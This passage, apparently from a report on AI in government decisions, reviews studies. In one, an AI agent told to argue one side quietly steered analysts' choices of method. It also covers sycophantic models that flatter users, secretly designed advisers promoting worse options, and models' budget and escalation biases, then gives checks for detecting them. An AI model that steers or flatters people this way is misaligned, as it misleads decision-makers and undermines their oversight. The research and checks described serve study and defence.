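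The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect. It raised the chance of a matching recommendation by 17 percentage points, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time if the lean had no effect. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5 per cent. However, the four leans on method were enough to predict 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or stop the service, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. By the time the analysts reached the final question, their estimate was already above or below the board's threshold, which left little to argue about.

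Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their choices correctly. But when they explained those choices in writing, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Those who had followed the agent's every lean on method were about as confident in their conclusions as those who had rejected at least one, averaging 71 and 73 out of 100. A minister who asked such an analyst "are you sure, and why?" would get a confident answer with good reasons, but would not learn where the reasons came from.

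### How a choice of method can decide a policy

In a simplified version of the Greenfields case, for example, nine small farms grow 10 tonnes each, and the service raises their output by 6 per cent. A tenth farm grows 110 tonnes and gains nothing. If the analyst weights every farm equally, the average gain is 5.4 per cent, and the board extends the service. If the analyst weights farms by output, the gain is 5.4 tonnes on a harvest of 200, or 2.7 per cent, and the board stops the service.

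Both calculations are correct. The first describes what the service does for a typical member, and the second describes what it does for the harvest. Choosing between them means deciding whom the cooperative is for. That decision belongs to the board, but in the code it is a single setting that the board will probably never see.

The same thing could happen in the epidemic. The health minister, who narrowly prefers a general closure (D), would switch to targeted protection (B) if the estimate of deaths under B fell by 450. Suppose the agent that builds the model must assume what share of infected people will isolate if they get sick pay, and the evidence supports anything from 60 to 75 per cent. If assuming 75 per cent rather than 60 lowers the estimate by 450, the agent's choice would make a divided cabinet unanimous, and the ministers would think they had agreed on the facts.

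Choices like these can matter even when no person does the analysis. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), researchers had AI systems test the same hypothesis on the same data many times, varying the model and the wording of the prompt. Another AI system screened each analysis for valid methods. Across three datasets, the analyses often disagreed on whether the data supported the hypothesis.

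### How far the trial reaches

The main reason not to apply the 86 per cent figure directly to government is that the agent in Anthropic's trial was told to argue for one side, and an ordinary system may push less hard. But ordinary systems do have preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. The trial did not measure how often people follow the agent's preference when it has not been told to defend it.

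The trial also had only one task, which used synthetic data about an invented organisation, and the result affected nobody. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. A health official with twenty years' experience of epidemics might be harder to sway. However, *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that none of experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably changed the agent's influence. The trial had only 50 participants, though, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

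The researchers registered their plan for analysing the results only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result, and doing it late weakens that protection. Late registration is unlikely to explain a 72-point effect in a randomised trial, but it is a stronger reason for caution about weaker results. The 82 per cent prediction needs particular care because it came from an exploratory analysis that was not one of the registered tests.

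Expertise seems to help more when there are mistakes to find. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often slowed down, broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, though they completed less of the test. But an expert who checks for errors will find nothing wrong with either way of counting farms. A cabinet could therefore have excellent technical reviewers and still adopt the system's preferences.

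None of this makes a good case for banning the agent. Another 11 analysts in Anthropic's trial chose to work without AI, and six of them made serious mistakes in their methods or code, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. They also took a median of 90 minutes, against 65 for those who used it. The group was very small, and because its members chose not to use the agent, they may have differed from the others in skill or habits. Still, a government that gave up these tools to avoid their leanings might end up with more wrong figures.

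### Models with different priorities

A model's preference about a technical setting can be hard to see, but researchers can observe its priorities directly by asking it to divide a budget. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the national social budgets of Spain ($390 billion) and Germany ($1.2 trillion) among twelve areas. Each model received a short description of the country's problems and divided each budget six times, which produced 48 allocations in total.

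All four models gave much less to pensions than European governments do. They allocated an average of 15.3 per cent in Spain and 14.1 per cent in Germany, while governments spend about 40 to 45 per cent of their social budgets on pensions and older people. In Spain, that would mean about $60 billion instead of at least $156 billion. The researchers had expected the models to give housing too little, but they gave it about four times its real share. They gave employment about twice its real share.

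The models also differed from one another. GPT-4o gave pensions only about 8 per cent in each country, while Claude gave them 25.6 per cent in Spain and 19.7 per cent in Germany. Claude concentrated its money on a few areas, while Grok spread its money widely. Only Claude changed its budget substantially between the two countries. A model's country of origin did not help predict its priorities. The two most similar models were Claude, an American model, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one.

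This is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears. The models had to fund education, justice and the environment from the same total, while the real shares describe a narrower budget, so the comparison exaggerates the gap on pensions. The prompts mentioned housing shortages in both countries, so a model that responded by spending more on housing was arguably following instructions. A departure from current spending isn't necessarily a fault either, since a government that asks for a fresh budget may want something different. A finance minister would worry more that the models seem not to have accounted for how hard it is to cut pensions people already receive. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were also old models by the time of the experiment in April 2026, so the particular numbers are weak evidence about the models in use now.

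People may adopt such priorities. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe 2024 experiments by Fisher and colleagues in which people divided a budget among four areas of government before and after talking to a model with a liberal lean, a conservative lean or none. Participants moved towards the model's position even when it conflicted with their own politics. Knowing more about AI reduced the effect but did not remove it.

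In foreign policy, a model's advice can depend on which country is asking. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* reports on a test with 400 scenarios and more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs. Some models recommended escalating a crisis much more readily than others. All were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising Russia or China. The models also strongly favoured international cooperation, especially for the United States and Britain. CSIS traces these patterns to the training data and thinks careful instructions and further training could reduce them.

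The test dates from around early 2025. Several generations of models have since replaced the ones it covered, so it is now more useful as a design than as a description of any current system. Testing a model only on American crises would have shown how readily it recommends escalation, but not that its advice changes with the country's name. A cabinet could use the same method by asking a question about an epidemic in its own country, then substituting another country and seeing whether the advice changes.

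### Models that rarely hesitate

A model can also mislead by being decisive about a choice that divides people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models 14 choices that an earlier study had put to people. In each choice, two patients need the same kidney but differ in one or more of age, drinking habits and number of dependent relatives. Nine choices varied only one of these features, and five set features against each other. Each model answered the full set 60 times.

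On average, about 17 per cent of people disagreed with the majority choice, while the models strayed from their own most common answer between 0.2 and 6 per cent of the time. The models mostly shared people's preference for younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they treated dependants differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku even preferred the patient with fewer dependants.

Part of this comparison is unfair to the models. The 17 per cent reflects disagreement between different people, and a single person who answered the same question 60 times might be as consistent as the models. The test of indecision is more informative. The researchers offered the models a third answer, such as flipping a coin, and the models rarely chose it, although people in similar studies often did. Further training on a small number of human decisions made the models express more indecision, but the cases in which they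 were undecided still did not match people's.

Models have shown the same difficulty when judging on behalf of someone else. CLASH, a dataset that Ayoung Lee and colleagues released in 2025, contains 345 high-stakes dilemmas and nearly 3,800 descriptions of people with different values who might face them. The model has to say whether a particular person would find an action acceptable, and sometimes the right answer is that the person would be torn. In the first round of tests, the strongest models, including GPT-4o, recognised fewer than half of those cases. They did much better when the person's values clearly favoured one answer.

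Both studies used models that are now old, and the kidney dilemmas leave out most of what a transplant team would consider. But the health minister is the kind of person who might be torn, because giving deaths slightly less weight would favour B over D. A system that answered only "D" would be correct about the total but would hide how close the choice was. Officials can reduce this risk by asking for a sensitivity analysis as well as a recommendation.

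### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they would like to hear. A system's own lean is the same for every user, but a sycophantic system could tell the education minister that closing schools saves few lives and the health minister that it saves many.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) analyses the problem with a mathematical model. In the model, the AI knows more than the user about a fact that matters to the user's decision. It aims both to be accurate and to leave users feeling that they are well off, so it has a reason to slant its advice towards what they would like to believe.

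Suppose closing schools would prevent either 400 or 1,600 deaths, and the education minister, who wants to keep them open, hopes for the lower number. If the system always subtracts 200 from the true figure, it reports 200 or 1,400. A minister who knows this can add the 200 back and recover the true figure.

But the system's answers may also change less than the truth does. It might report about 300 when the true answer is 400 and about 600 when it is 1,600. If its answers also vary by up to 200 from one session to the next, even a minister who knows exactly how the system behaves can't tell from a reply of 450 whether the true answer is 400 or 1,600. Egorov and Sonin find that sophisticated users face this problem. They can filter out the predictable flattery but still learn less than they would from an honest adviser.

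Users who underestimate the flattery do worse because they mistake it for information. The education minister would come to believe that closures save few people, while the health minister would believe that they save many. Their difference in values would have become a disagreement about facts, and each could cite the same system as evidence.

The model also implies that better-informed people receive more informative advice with less political tilt, so the ministers who most need help would get the worst advice. Becoming more sophisticated can help users interpret advice but also make the advice itself worse. Political distortion does the most harm when people's wishes conflict with their existing beliefs, and less when the two match, which contradicts the usual picture of an echo chamber. A plausible reason is that someone who wants schools open and already thinks closures are useless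 needs no reassurance. A minister facing a value conflict is more like someone who wants schools open but fears that closures would save thousands of lives, and that person has a lot to gain from reassurance.

These results depend on assumptions about idealised users and an idealised AI, so they do not show how sycophantic any real system is. Experiments do show that people reward sycophancy. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched their own views. Developers use such ratings to train models, which encourages flattery. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. Participants who discussed a personal quarrel with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up, yet rated its answers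 as better. Personal quarrels are very different from decisions about an epidemic, but leaders probably like agreement as much as anyone else.

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, who studies how leaders judge other countries' intentions, warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026) that AI may amplify leaders' own biases by returning their assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". Flattery from an aide is easier to recognize than the same opinion in a neatly formatted assessment with sources, which may look like independent confirmation.

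Asking leaders whether they found the system helpful will not expose the problem. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that tested hidden steering, a different fault from sycophancy. Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people rate four options before and after consulting an AI adviser, in decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle criticism at work. Some advisers were secretly designed to promote a worse option. They increased preference for it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Between 76 and 87 per cent of users still called the misleading advisers helpful.

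### Six checks

Officials can test for leans and sycophancy without access to a model's code or training data. Each check finds some problems and misses others.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers write down a view before seeing the system's | Whether the advice changed their minds | Whether they had a good reason to change; influence on a minister who had no view |
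| Officials repeat the request with the opposite preference stated | Sycophancy | A lean that stays the same whoever asks |
| Officials put the same request to several models | Leans that differ between models | Leans that the models share |
| Officials change the order of the options | A tendency to favour an option because of its place in the list | A preference for what an option contains |
| A second system argues for the option that the first one rejected | Arguments and evidence that the first left out | Anything both leave out; which side is right |
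| Analysts rerun the figures with other defensible methods | Choices of method that decide the result | Choices that nobody thought to list |

Writing a view down takes little effort. A note that gives a reason, such as "B, because I doubt that parents can keep teenagers at home for six weeks", is more useful than "B" alone, since ministers can later see whether the advice addressed their reason or merely replaced it. The note probably won't stop them from being swayed, given how many analysts in Anthropic's trial dropped a view they had already stated. Ministers should also keep the note private at first, because people who have committed themselves in front of colleagues may start defending their position.

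Leaders should not type their own view into the system. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for users' opinions before giving their own, which would avoid anchoring users on the agent's answer. But a sycophantic system could use those opinions to flatter them. Leaders can avoid both problems by writing their view on paper before they see the system's answer.

Officials should start a new session when they repeat a request with the opposite preference, so that the earlier answer does not affect the later one. They should also ask for estimates and recommendations separately. If the minister says that cost matters more than deaths, the recommendation should change, but the estimate of how many people will die should stay the same.

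Egorov and Sonin offer a more precise version, in which the tester varies what users want independently of what they already believe. For the school closure, the tester would write four requests, one for each combination of what the minister hopes to do (keep schools open or close them) and how many deaths the minister expects a closure to prevent (few or many). If the system's estimate changes with the minister's hopes while the stated beliefs stay the same, the system is flattering the minister. Egorov and Sonin show that this approach can also measure how strongly the AI's answers respond to the truth, even though the tester can't vary the truth itself.

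Comparing models would have revealed that GPT-4o allocated much less to pensions than Claude did, but not that both allocated less than real governments do. Models learn from much of the same text, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked separately. Agreement between repeated runs of one model is weaker still, since the model may lean the same way every time.

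The order of options can strongly affect an AI system's judgment. In 2023 Peiyi Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT compare its own answers with those of a weaker chatbot. By changing which answer came first, they could make the weaker chatbot win on 66 of 80 questions. Current models may be much less sensitive to order, but officials can test for this quickly. With four packages, they can send four requests, each with a different package first. They can also replace the packages' names with letters, because a name such as "targeted protection" sounds more appealing than "general closure".

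Having a second system argue the other side addresses the apparent source of the agent's influence in Anthropic's trial. KIberblick reports that the agent did not deceive anyone but rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. Turner suggests giving an agent standing instructions to point out such choices and explain the alternatives. The trial did not test either remedy. A second system can also make an easy decision look evenly balanced by arguing fluently for a poor option. It should therefore have to state what evidence would change the conclusion, and a person should check whether that evidence exists.

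Rerunning the figures is the most direct way to check choices of method. Greenfields had four such choices with two options each, which makes 16 possible analyses, and an agent can run them all in the time an analyst once needed for one. If the gain passes the threshold in 15 of them, the board need not worry much about method. If it passes in eight, the board should find out which choice makes the difference and settle that choice itself. Eight out of 16 does not mean a 50 per cent chance that the service works, because some methods may suit the board's purpose better than others.

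It makes sense for the ministers to concentrate on the figures that could change the decision. The death estimate for B is one, but the exact cost of closing schools under E is not, because no plausible correction would make E the best package. If a check finds a bias, officials can keep using the system and tell the ministers which assumption it made, what the alternative was and how the alternative would change the result.

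### Human advisers also have leans

Critics of this checking can say that governments have always relied on biased advisers. Health officials tend to put health first, Treasury officials worry about money, and experts are often unaware of what influences them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, were swayed as much as students were. The students admitted that the listed price had influenced them, while most of the agents denied it and credited their professional judgement. The analysts at Greenfields seem rather similar to the agents.

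The objection is right that leaning towards one side should not disqualify an adviser. It also exposes a gap in the evidence, because Anthropic's trial had no group working with a human colleague who argued for an assigned side. The trial therefore cannot show that people defer to an AI agent more than they would to a confident person. An experienced colleague might have changed as many minds.

Ministers usually have some idea which way their human advisers lean. When a Treasury official calls a package unaffordable, the health minister can take the official's job into account and ask the health department for a second opinion. But few ministers could say which way a particular model leans on sick pay, and that may change when the developer releases a new version.

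Human advisers also tend to differ from one another, while many people can use the same model. Suppose the three ministries each run the Greenfields analysis separately with the agent that made the same five choices in 91 per cent of runs. All three would make those choices about three times in four (0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 0.75). A minister who heard the same conclusion from three departments would naturally trust it more, though all three might reflect the same bias in the agent. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's researchers warn of this kind of false consensus. In a separate post about a survey of 1,260 social scientists, Anthropic raises the wider concern that AI's characteristic choices of method could shape how people understand their economy and society.

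Officials can test an AI system for preferences far more thoroughly than they can test a human adviser. They can ask a model the same question a hundred times, changing one word each time, and it need not remember the previous attempts. A permanent secretary would not tolerate this, and would remember the earlier questions, which would make the later answers useless. A government that ran these tests could know more about its software's preferences than it has ever known about its officials'. Without the tests it would know less, because it can at least guess at officials' preferences from their departmental loyalties.

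## Seeking agreement among leaders who still disagree

Suppose officials have checked the figures and checked the software for bias, and the health minister still wants a general closure (D) while the other two want targeted protection (B). All three accept the same forecasts, so they disagree only because their values differ. Software can still help them look for agreement. A language model can draft a statement that all three might sign, and a search program can look for packages that nobody has proposed.

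Researchers have tested AI mediation mainly on members of the public. The dispute over the Colorado River is a full example of search. Seven American states spent years arguing over how to share the river's shrinking water supply, while their officials had a public tool for comparing policies.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* that it works like a mediator who meets each side in private before proposing something everyone might accept.

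Each member of a group of about five writes a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements based on these paragraphs. A second model uses each member's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The software treats these predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the top drafts. The members then rank those drafts themselves and write private criticisms of the winning draft. The system produces revised drafts, and the members rank again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

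The three ministers might get these drafts, with the predicted rankings shown beside them.

| Draft | Health | Education | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep schools open throughout | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Protect those most at risk, and close schools only if hospitals are about to overflow | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
| Close schools and workplaces until infections fall | 1st | 3rd | 3rd |

The software compares the drafts in pairs. Two ministers prefer the hospital draft to the one that keeps schools open throughout, and two prefer it to the general closure draft, so it wins even though only the finance minister ranks it first. This method also stops several near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

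The winning draft may have won because it was vague. The health minister could take "about to overflow" to mean that 70 per cent of intensive-care beds are full, while the education minister takes it to mean 95 per cent. They would have signed the same sentence and still disagree about when to close the schools. They could discover this during the round of criticism if one of them asks for a number.

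### The 2024 experiments

Tessler and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare it with human mediators, they formed 75 groups and picked one member of each to write statements. These writers received some training and a generous bonus for every statement their group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the person's 44 per cent. The machine's lead was modest, and the writers were amateurs, so professional mediators might have done better. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

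Criticism improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised version to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have been rewarding their own effort, so the researchers had new participants write criticisms and then judge drafts from systems that were or were not given those criticisms. Participants still ranked the drafts that used the criticisms higher.

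Participants' views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages for and against, so a group that split four to one scored 60 points. On average the score rose by about eight points, and in the first set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups that only read one another's opinions did not converge. But in an exploratory analysis, groups converged about as much when they had preferred the human mediator's statement, so the private drafting process may matter more than the AI, and a cabinet secretary could try the same process without AI.

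The system's statements reflected the minority's opinions as well as the majority's. In groups that disagreed, 29 per cent of participants were in the minority, and their opinions had 29 per cent of the weight in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Participants still moved towards the majority's position more often than towards the minority's. After about 60 per cent of discussions, they reported that their view had not changed.

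The team repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, but views on Brexit did not change. Ministers whose views are as settled as most people's views on Brexit probably won't change them much either.

### Criticism and later work

No independent team seems to have replicated the comparison with human mediators as of late 2026. Critics have focused on what the results mean. Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, suggest that participants may trust the system because they misunderstand how its makers' choices, such as the ranking method, shape the result. People who think a computer is neutral may accept a statement they would have questioned if it came from a colleague.

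Those choices can decide which statement wins. In an earlier version, DeepMind researchers tried scoring each draft by the group's average approval and also by the approval of its least satisfied member. Suppose the three ministers would rate one draft 6, 6 and 2 out of 7, and another 4, 4 and 4. The first has the higher average, 4.7 against 4, but its lowest rating is 2, against 4 for the second. The ministers, rather than the software, should choose between these rules, because the choice determines how much a lone dissenter counts.

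A more basic objection is that agreement may be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, a 2026 review of such systems, describes Volpe's argument that building a system to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people reason for themselves. Volpe adds that Habermas never said discussion should be organised to produce consensus. In a cabinet, if the health minister thinks B will cause 3,000 unnecessary deaths, colleagues need to hear that plainly, and a statement everyone can sign may leave it out. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can also record what members disagree about.

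People may also dislike the idea of an AI mediator more than they dislike its results. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) contrasts the British experiments with a less favourable survey of 1,850 people in Germany. Respondents said how useful AI would be for several tasks in a public discussion, but they did not judge anything an AI had written.

Later projects have used these methods in harder settings. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders during the war. The organisers used votes to find opinions that people on different sides shared, had a language model turn them into statements, and asked human experts to review the wording. Each final statement, including five addressed to world leaders, had the support of at least 84 per cent of the peacebuilders on each side. This is impressive in such a bitter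 conflict, but peacebuilders had already chosen to look for common ground, so the result does not show that their governments would have signed the statements.

Mediators can also look for trades. Suppose the ministers must decide whether schools stay open and whose budget pays for testing. Each divides 100 points between the two issues to show how much they matter. The education minister gives 70 to schools and 30 to testing, and the finance minister does the reverse. Each gets 50 points if they compromise halfway on both issues, but 70 if each wins the issue that matters more to them. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) used a similar division of points to compare language models with novice human mediators. Participants earned more money for achieving what they had said was important. They divided the points again afterwards, and their first and second answers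 had a correlation of only 0.58. A mediator that relied on a minister's first answers could therefore propose a trade the minister no longer wanted.

Having AI systems play the ministers would be quicker, but the systems may agree too readily to show what the ministers would accept. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared 100 real groups with simulated groups given the same starting beliefs. Only 24 per cent of the real groups reached full consensus, and the simulated groups did so far more often. This was partly because about a fifth of the people said nothing, while almost every simulated member spoke, but the simulated groups still agreed too readily when the researchers allowed for that. A simulated cabinet might therefore agree on B even if the real health minister would resign over it.

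### How ministers differ from citizens

People in the British experiments could change their minds without consequences. They were strangers, nobody would hold them to the statement, and it did not bind anyone. The education minister's department expects the minister to defend its schools, the minister has to meet teachers' unions on Monday, and voters may remember a promise to keep classrooms open. Even if the minister privately accepts a four-week closure, signing a statement that says so could do serious political damage.

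That gives ministers a reason to misstate their views. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that the system assumes people are sincere, and that some may learn to manipulate it with practice. Using rankings limits the effect of exaggeration, because calling a closure "catastrophic" gives a minister no more votes than calling it "unwise". But the drafting model also reads the opinions. If the education minister writes that no school may ever close, all the drafts might shift towards that position before anyone ranks them. The researchers do not know whether people would take part in good faith when real political power was at stake.

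Some of the system's advantages also disappear in a cabinet. Its ability to process opinions from hundreds of people is of little use to three ministers, who can read one another's views in five minutes. Anonymity lets citizens speak freely, but ministers would recognise who wrote what. Private mediation also prevents people from building trust face to face, and ministers will need that trust when the policy meets difficulties.

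For ministers, the most promising use of AI mediation is limited to the first phase of negotiating a text, with the hardest points left to ordinary bargaining. Tessler and colleagues raise this as a speculative possibility. In the epidemic, a draft might record that all three ministers support testing in care homes and sick pay, both of which are in B, and that they disagree only about what should trigger a wider closure. The ministers could start the agreed measures at once and spend their meeting on the trigger.

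### The dispute over the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in the south-western United States and Mexico. The Colorado River Compact of 1922 divided it between an Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and a Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). Each basin got 7.5 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres), and a later treaty promised Mexico 1.5 million, for a total of 16.5 million. From 2012 to 2021, the driest ten years on record, the river's natural flow averaged 11.8 million acre-feet a year, according to *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) by the Bureau of Reclamation, the Interior Department agency that runs the main dams.

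For years, water stored in two huge reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, covered the difference, and their levels fell. The rules for operating them date from 2007 and expire in 2026, so the states needed new rules. The Lower Basin wanted all seven states to share the cuts in the driest years. The Upper Basin refused compulsory cuts, arguing that it uses far less than its share and already runs short of water in years with little snow.

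The states in the two basins also read the compact differently. It forbids the Upper Basin from causing the flow at Lees Ferry, the dividing point between the basins, to fall below 75 million acre-feet over any ten consecutive years. Lower Basin states treat this as a duty to deliver that much water whatever the weather. Upper Basin states say they haven't violated the compact if drought, rather than their own use, reduces the flow. No court has settled the question. Both sides can learn from better forecasts when the flow is likely to fall below the limit, but not who must give up water when it does.

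### Searching for reservoir policies

A policy for Lake Mead sets how much to cut deliveries as the lake falls. It might cut 500,000 acre-feet a year when the surface drops below 1,050 feet above sea level, and a million below 1,025 feet. With up to six such steps, there are far too many combinations for people to compare.

In *Interactive and Multimetric Robustness Tradeoffs in the Colorado River Basin* (2023), Nathan Bonham, then a doctoral student at the University of Colorado Boulder, and colleagues describe searching the possible policies with Borg, an evolutionary algorithm that improves solutions by imitating natural selection. Borg creates a policy, and the bureau's simulation of the river calculates what would happen under it. The simulation scores the policy on eight objectives, such as how often Lake Powell would fall too low to generate electricity and how large the worst yearly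 shortage in the Lower Basin would be. Borg keeps a policy unless another does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. It then combines and alters the policies it kept to make new ones, and repeats the process.

This is called many-objective search because the program does not merge the eight scores into one. Nobody therefore has to set weights in advance, such as how much electricity is worth a farmer's lost water. After thousands of rounds, the search produced an efficient set of 463 policies. Some cut deliveries early to protect the reservoirs, while others kept deliveries high and let the reservoirs fall.

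During the search, Borg tests policies against a narrow range of conditions, often based on the historical record. A policy that does well in those conditions may fail in a drier century, so the researchers then tested all 463 policies in 500 possible futures. The futures varied in river flow, the starting levels of the lakes, and demand in the Upper Basin. Some of the river flows were reconstructed from evidence of ancient droughts, and some came from climate models.

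### Deep uncertainty and robustness

Nobody knows which of those futures is most likely. Climate scientists expect less water in the river but disagree about how much less and how soon. This is deep uncertainty, which means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on how the system works.

Planners usually deal with uncertainty by running a policy through a set of possible river flows and counting how often something goes wrong. If Lake Powell falls too low in 10 per cent of the runs, they report a 10 per cent risk. But a set based on the past century may give a risk of 10 per cent where one based on the past 25 years gives 40. Planners may overlook serious dangers if the set they choose proves too wet, or impose unnecessary cuts if it proves too dry.

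The bureau instead asked how well each policy would do across a very wide range of futures. Its training slides, *Post-2026 Integrated Technical Education Workgroup Session 5* (Bureau of Reclamation, 2023), give a simple example in which a policy is acceptable in a given future if Lake Mead stays above 1,000 feet for more than 85 per cent of the next ten years. If policy A passes this test in 60 per cent of futures and policy B in 80 per cent, B is more robust. This does not mean that B has an 80 per cent chance of success, because the planners chose the futures to cover what might happen, without claiming that each was equally likely.

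A second step, vulnerability analysis, looks for the conditions that make a policy fail. A machine-learning program compares the futures in which a policy passes with those in which it fails, and finds the river flow that best separates them. For one of the bureau's options, called Supply Driven, Lake Powell was likely to fall below 3,500 feet if the worst ten-year drought averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The drought of 2012 to 2021 was slightly worse than that. A leader can use this result without trusting anyone's probabilities, by asking whether the coming decades will be wetter than the recent past.

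The slides also use "deep uncertainty" for cases where people cannot agree on how to balance their priorities. It seems clearer to separate this disagreement from uncertainty about the future, as George did, because even a perfect snowfall forecast would not settle whether Arizona or Colorado should use less water.

### How the choice of measure can hide a shortage

The many ways to measure robustness can favour different policies. The invented example below compares two policies across five futures. Each figure is the largest yearly shortage, in millions of acre-feet.

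| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Future 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Policy Q | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

If states can tolerate a shortage of up to 0.6 million, P keeps shortages within that limit in four futures out of five and Q in only one. By that measure, which analysts call satisficing, P is far more robust. A cautious planner who compares the worst cases would choose Q, because its largest shortage is 1.2 million and P's is 3.5 million. Q also has lower average regret, at 0.24 million compared with 0.46 million for P. Regret is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available one.

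Bonham and colleagues found the same problem in the real policies. They began with three requirements from earlier research. Two protected the lake levels, and the third limited the average shortage to less than 600,000 acre-feet a year. They kept the 14 policies that met each requirement in at least 70 per cent of futures and that no other policy dominated on these measures.

In the worst case, five of the 14 policies led to very severe shortages in a single year, roughly a million acre-feet larger than under the other nine. The first measure had hidden these shortages because an average can stay low despite one disastrous year, and because a policy that fails badly counts the same as one that barely fails. A city that chose from the 14 might not have learned about the danger until its supply ran short.

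The researchers therefore advise people to look at several measures before deciding which ones matter to them. They cite an earlier workshop in which seven of nine water managers changed their choice of policy after seeing four objectives instead of two. This fits the evidence that people form preferences as they compare options. But a negotiator could also search the more than 50 combinations of objective and measure in the researchers' software for the one that makes a favoured policy look best. It would help if the parties agreed on a few measures before seeing how the policies ranked, then checked the others for bad results they hadn't expected.

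### The public web tool

The Bureau of Reclamation adapted this research into a free website that was open from November 2023 to March 2026. Visitors could explore hundreds of ready-made strategies or design their own, set their own standards for acceptable results, and see where each strategy failed. The site tested strategies against 8,400 futures, which combined 400 sequences of river flow, seven levels of Upper Basin demand and three starting levels for the lakes. Visitors did not need to know how to run the bureau's model.

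By November 2025, 791 people had registered and created 356 strategies. The bureau says the tool played a major part in shaping one option in its draft environmental impact statement, the study that American law requires before a major federal decision. The tool also helped the bureau, the National Park Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service agree on goals for another option. For the statement, specialists met three to six times on each of 17 subjects, including fish, electricity and air quality, to decide what would count as acceptable.

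The bureau concludes that the work strengthened relationships across the basin and produced new measures of performance, but it is assessing its own project. It does not report how many of the 791 users were negotiators or whether any of them changed position, and it assumes that many learned something valuable. Bonham and colleagues called for workshops, surveys and later reviews to test whether such tools work. Those would have been most informative while the negotiators were still using this tool.

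In *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, Bonham (2023) also developed a method for finding compromises. It uses a self-organising map, a machine-learning technique that places similar policies close together on a grid. If two negotiators prefer policies in different corners, they can look at the policies in between. The method can find a policy that is fairly good for both sides, but they must still want a compromise.

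### From deadlock to the courts

The states did not reach an agreement. The Interior Department issued its final impact statement in July 2026, and on 21 August Secretary Doug Burgum signed a ten-year framework, along with detailed rules for 2027 and 2028. The two lakes together held less water than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963. The department said that the rules drew on proposals from both basins and from tribes (Interior Department, 2026).

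Arizona will lose 760,000 acre-feet a year under the rules, about 27 per cent of its supply and 48 per cent more than its previous cut, according to ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026). Nevada had already sued the federal government by early September. *Everyone loses if the Colorado River compact heads to Supreme Court* (Thakore, 2026) reports that experts fear litigation would be expensive and achieve little.

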